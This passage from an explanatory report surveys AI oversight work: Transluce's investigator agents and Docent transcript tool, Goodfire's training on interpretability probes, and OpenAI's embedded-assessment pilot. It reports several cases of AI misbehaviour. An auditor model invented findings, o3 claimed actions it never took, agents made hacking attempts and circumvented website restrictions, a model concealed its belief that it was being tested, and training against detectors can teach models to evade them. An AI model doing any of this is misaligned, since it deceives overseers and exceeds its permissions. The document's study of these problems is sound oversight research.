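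The evidence is better for the 9.11 and 9.9 case. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. The Monitor experiment had already shown that suppressing date neurons corrects the mistake. Such experiments are the best reply to the objection that automated explanations can sound right and be wrong, because they treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test whether changing the part of the model it names changes the behaviour as predicted.

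### Investigator agents

A Predictive Concept Decoder can help explain a model's behaviour on a given prompt, but someone has to find the prompt first. Transluce's investigator agents are AI models that search for prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in another model, the target.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) divides the search between two investigators. One turns a description of a behaviour into an example response, and the other looks for a prompt that makes the target give that response. The investigators first learn by imitation, using ordinary conversations in reverse to work back from a response to the prompt that produced it. They then generate their own prompts, and the researchers train them to prefer those that make the desired response more likely. A penalty discourages them from repeating strategies that earlier versions found,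 since one trick that always works would reveal little about the target's other weaknesses.

A separate model judges whether the target's response really shows the behaviour. For hallucinations, the researchers took 25 samples for each description and reported the success rate. They also used a graded score from a verifier model:

score = log p(a | R, y)

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to answer a, which states that response y meets description R. A score of zero means a probability of 100%, and a score of −1.2 means about 30%. The trained investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and brought out hallucinations 85% of the time.

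Those rates come from an agent that is searching for problems, so a regulator can't infer from them how often ordinary users will encounter one. Transluce's later work, described in *Transluce*, a recruitment page from the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, tried to get closer to answering that question. The later agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for success. This is difficult when the behaviour is rare. If one response in 10,000 shows it, an agent rewarded only for clear successes will almost never receive a reward. Transluce therefore guided the search with a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the target model's responses match the description of the behaviour.

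The agents used this method to search versions of the open models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found some that encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. This is more troubling than a successful jailbreak because a vulnerable user could trigger the behaviour by accident.

An agent rewarded for finding problems may also learn to invent them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a Claude model at Anthropic to investigate other models. With their first two reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They mostly solved the problem by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and by using targets with nothing to find for half of the training. A high success rate for Transluce's agents is therefore weak evidence unless the same judge also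 clears harmless responses.

### Docent and the Terminal-Bench case

A single prompt and response became less informative as AI systems began to carry out long tasks. An agent may write code, run it, read the errors and try again hundreds of times. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented a tool for analysing transcripts of such work, which can reveal broken tasks and unexpected behaviour.

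Docent searches the data attached to each run, such as the model's name and its score, then has a language model read the transcripts that the search selects. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the resulting report cites the runs behind each claim, and a "reading plan" lets the user trace the claim back to them. But each step can cite only the material it received directly, so a claim based on a summary of other summaries takes more work to trace.

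The clearest example is Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026). Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents carry out complex tasks through a computer's command line. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. When Transluce reran the test, the gap was 11.4 points. Transluce then used Docent to compare more than 100 failed runs with the other model's successful runs on the same task and look for patterns. It also used Docent to check the most promising pattern against the full set of runs.

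GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for its predecessor. It tended to choose slow approaches, such as training a model or installing large packages, and the test's instructions never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concluded in under an hour that time-outs were probably the cause. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher than its predecessor.

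That last result doesn't quite prove that the newer model is the better coder, because leaving out the tasks with time-outs also leaves out many of the slow ones, where the newer model's approach was a disadvantage. A user with a deadline may care about speed. But the leaderboard alone would have suggested that the newer model was less skilled, while the transcripts pointed to a mismatch between the model and the test. Terminal-Bench's developers have since adjusted the time and computing power for each task, and they report fewer time-outs in version 4.0.

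### From activations to public records

Docent analyses transcripts rather than activations, so it is not an interpretability tool in the sense used here. It is part of a wider shift in Transluce's work towards studying how models behave. Three of the seven research reports Transluce published in 2025 were evaluations of model behaviour. Its *Research* page lists 16 reports for 2026, including six evaluations and five investigations of incidents involving AI agents. One of the evaluations is on mental health, and another is on how aware models are of their users.

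Transluce's incident work began in September 2026, when it found traces of rogue agents, including hacking attempts, on urlquery.net, a public service for scanning web links. A week later it reported that agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also includes reports by volunteers. One found that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get around website restrictions while taking public benchmarks, but did not establish that any succeeded.

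These investigations need no permission from a developer, which fits the founders' argument well. One weakness is that public traces can show what an agent did but often not who ran it. In two of the three volunteer reports, the model and its operator are unknown, and an outsider who can't identify the model can't examine its activations.

Transcripts also present the problem of scale that Transluce set out to solve. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, as well as 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had used. METR gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). That is nearly 4% of what Transluce hoped to raise in a year. METR was also left unsure whether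 its AI readers had reported truthfully. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a similar tool in *Transect* (2026), which warns that such judgements can be wrong and advises reviewers to check both the original passages and how the analysis was done.

So far, the most practical oversight has come from reading what models write and do. Interpretability has a narrower role in cases where the text may leave something out, as with Goodfire's probes for reward hacking. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of evidence by training a large model on many experiments on another model, then having it answer questions about that model's behaviour. Testing alone could settle some of his questions, such as whether the model treats users differently once it infers their identity. Others are much harder to answer without looking inside the model,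 such as whether it has an objective that it would not admit to.

### Working without the leading models

Examining a model's internals requires access that the developers of the best closed models rarely give outsiders. When Transluce launched, one reader asked how its tools would work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights were not public. The neuron descriptions and the Predictive Concept Decoders both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already far from the frontier.

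Anthropic can examine the activations of its own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those words. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used this method to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic published the code and trained versions for open models, so outsiders can check the method, but they can't repeat the finding about Claude.

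Transluce's investigator agents and Docent need only a model's text, not access to its internals. In April 2025, Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it could not take, such as running code. To study internals, Transluce has moved to much larger open models. In August 2026 it published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which describes models that answer questions about another model's activations. Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but a finding about an open model may not hold for a closed one with different training.

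The remaining option is to persuade developers to give outsiders access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published an open letter in September 2026 asking all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. More than 200 people signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Two months later, OpenAI agreed to a six-week pilot. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cover models, their unedited written reasoning, transcripts and internal evaluations, but do not mention activations.

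## Two disputes: training on interpretability signals, and independence from AI developers

In February 2026 Goodfire proposed using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns from its data, an approach it calls intentional design. This goes further than using a probe to detect reward hacking, which does not change the model. Some researchers who support using probes for monitoring object to intentional design because they fear it would make models harder to check.

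### Choosing what a model learns

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Tom McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training a model on many such texts improves its arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time, and ordinary training on them can't produce the first effect without the second.

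To separate them, a researcher first has to find out what the text would teach. Training relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how small changes inside the model would affect its error. McGrath's example uses a sparse autoencoder to split the gradient by feature:

sᵢ = average over t of fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

Here t is a position in the text, fᵢ(t) is the strength of feature i at that position, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient at t is g(t), signed to point towards lower error. A high score suggests that training on the text would strengthen the feature.

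Suppose a one-word text has the gradient g = (2, 1). An arithmetic feature has the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 3, so it scores 3 × 2 = 6. A pirate feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 2, so it scores 2 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 4. In the real example, the update also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

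The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part of the gradient:

g′ = g − (d · g)d = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The pirate score is now zero, but the arithmetic score has also dropped, from 6 to 2.4, because the two directions overlap. McGrath's more basic objection to this method is that the training texts are still full of pirate speech, so the model still makes fewer errors if it learns to produce it. Later updates will create another representation of pirate speech that the deletion doesn't cover.

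McGrath's principle is therefore to avoid fighting the training process. He says suitable algorithms exist and lists several methods that inspired Goodfire's. One is preventative steering, in which researchers add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training. The model can then predict pirate speech well without changing its weights, and researchers remove the direction after training. Another is gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from chosen data to one part of the network so that researchers can later remove that part.

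McGrath acknowledges that a developer could solve the pirate problem without intentional design, by training the model to prefer solutions written in ordinary English. Intentional design would be more useful for lessons that nobody expects. For example, models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, have sometimes begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects. McGrath imagines a second model that monitors every update and selects what the first model should learn, based on a written set of principles. Goodfire's current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours.

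### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main published test uses a simpler method, which doesn't split the gradient at all. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, with the aim of making a model invent fewer facts. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, in four steps:

1. Collect long answers. The model answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history.
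2. Find doubtful claims. One probe located the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimated the chance that each one was a hallucination.
3. Ask the model to reconsider. For each doubtful claim, the model chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and wrote a short passage to do so.
4. Score the passage. Another probe estimated whether the passage had dealt with the error. There was one such probe for retractions and one for corrections.

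Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search, labelled the examples on which the researchers trained the probes. The original Gemma model also judged whether each passage was readable and on topic, and the researchers multiplied the three scores:

reward = readability × relevance × probe score

A passage that fooled the probe but read like nonsense would therefore earn little.

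The most important choice was to run the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model, reading its activations as it processed the passage. This meant the model in training could raise its reward only by changing the text. If the probes had read its own activations, it could have raised its reward by changing those without writing anything better.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, mostly by catching errors as the model wrote. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model on its own, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer, which made the model more careful in what it wrote next. The 58% reduction also required the model to write 32 versions of each correction, from which one was selected using the scoring probes. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original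 model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so about half the benefit was available without training on the probes.

The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve by saying less. Its results on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The ninetyfold saving that Goodfire advertises for its probes comes from this experiment, in which computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800.

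Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the scoring probes still worked on the trained model. The probes selected equally good corrections whether they were run on its activations or the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run, and the researchers accept that further training might change the result. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were real errors. These figures are weaker evidence about whether the model learned to evade probes, because the training never rewarded it for satisfying the monitoring probes. Gemini both labelled the training examples and judged the final answers, so any labelling mistakes could have carried over into the results. The researchers audited some of its judgements by hand.

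### The risk of losing a safety check

Training a model against a detector rewards anything that lowers the detector's score. The model can give up the bad behaviour or continue it in a form the detector misses, and the score looks the same in both cases. Some AI safety writers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". McGrath agrees that naive versions teach models to evade the detector, but says that fairly simple changes, such as the frozen copy, have worked in Goodfire's tests.

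The frozen copy is a good solution for hallucinations because a false date appears in the text it processes. It would probably help less with hidden intentions. If a model gave a harmless-looking answer for a bad reason, the copy would receive only the answer, and its activations might contain no trace of the reason. Safety researchers most want interpretability for cases like this, which the hallucination experiment doesn't test.

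Training on interpretability signals also creates a problem for developers who want to use interpretability as a final check. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested treating it as a "test set", meaning evidence kept out of training so that it can show whether the training worked. Goodfire proposes to keep such a check by training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools run constantly and so must use little compute, which would make sparse autoencoders suitable. Developers test a finished model far less often, so they could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model or systems that answer questions about its activations. Transluce builds such question-answering systems, so its public tools might be useful for checking models that Goodfire had helped to train.

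McGrath acknowledges a limit to this plan. The most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information. If training led a model to represent something in a way that violated this assumption, both the training tools and the test tools could miss it. He is more hopeful about methods that can express a wider range of patterns, but describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

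Separate tools could also lose their independence through repeated use. Suppose a model with a serious flaw has a 10% chance of passing the final test, and a developer retrains and retests it up to ten times without removing the flaw. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the flawed model eventually passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer would have selected for evasion without connecting the test to training. The reliability of a held-out test therefore depends on the developer's rules for what happens after a failure.

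Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind and commented on McGrath's essay, has argued that researchers should study the use of model internals in training instead of treating it as forbidden. He points out that safety researchers elsewhere already work on it. He thinks the methods could help a great deal with alignment and that it would be a mistake not to find out, but he does not conclude that developers should use them on their leading models now. His position seems the better one on the present evidence, since experiments on small models can test whether the feared evasion happens.

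The objection to Goodfire in particular is that a company with customers may not wait for the answer. It is unclear how much of its income depends on intentional design. McGrath calls the method central to Goodfire's work on alignment, but he also describes it as a long-term goal and gives equal prominence to learning new science from models. The Rakuten filter and the Alzheimer's research didn't require it, but Silico is a product for people who train models, and Goodfire's work at OpenAI also concerns training.

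### Two agreements with OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would examine its models from the inside. Besides Goodfire and Transluce, they were METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. OpenAI put all four under the same heading, but Goodfire's task is quite different from Transluce's:

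| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitor and debug training runs, and improve alignment | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Payment | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Model internals, using Goodfire's platform | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
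| Redaction | Specific terms unclear | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Findings as the work progresses | A final report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Contract work normally involves payment, but this description alone doesn't establish that OpenAI paid Goodfire. Such work can still make a model safer, because OpenAI's researchers can fix a fault Goodfire finds during training without waiting for a public report. But the public learns only what Goodfire later publishes, and can't treat the work as an independent assessment of OpenAI.

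Transluce has more of the protections needed for an independent verdict. It controls its report and can say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI nevertheless controls much of the assessment. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that OpenAI's evaluations missed deception in that model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

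### Money and ownership

Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still has financial ties to the industry. In its independence policy, it discloses large donations from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and smaller ones from OpenAI employees, so readers can take these ties into account. Transluce also plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This makes its assessment easier to compare with others, although Transluce helped set the standard as the Forum's chair.

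Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has owned shares in Goodfire since 2025 and stands to gain from its success. Goodfire is now studying OpenAI's training runs. Owning shares doesn't by itself give Anthropic access to the secrets of Goodfire's clients, but OpenAI has to trust Goodfire to keep its secrets. Goodfire would lose much of its business if developers stopped trusting it with their models.

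During the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information. OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. "Valuable" could mean more useful to the world, worth more to shareholders, or both.

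A sale to OpenAI would have ended Goodfire's claim to be an outside assessor, and other developers might have hesitated to give it access to their models. Staying separate keeps those customers, but Goodfire still has a reason to keep OpenAI happy, because the two have discussed a price and talks could resume. Transluce is a charity without shareholders, so it can't be bought in the same way.

### The promise of employee-like access

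In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

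The November agreements offer much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees can tell an assessor what it has overlooked. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

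OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That doesn't address the complaint about employees and Slack, though it may well be true of the systems each group studies.

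The assessors don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and calls the pilot a first step. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and treats the right to explain those limits publicly as essential. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI isn't allowed to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

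Apollo has since become more critical. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. An inconclusive report would be a more serious problem than an unfavourable one, because readers could easily mistake a failure to find misbehaviour for evidence that there was none.

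With inside access at Anthropic, METR reported in November that AI was significantly speeding up the company's development of new models, which outsiders could not have measured. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI could make the same argument about much of what Transluce will examine.

Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Until they do, Transluce has to publish its first report knowing that OpenAI can still withhold the access Transluce wants for the second.
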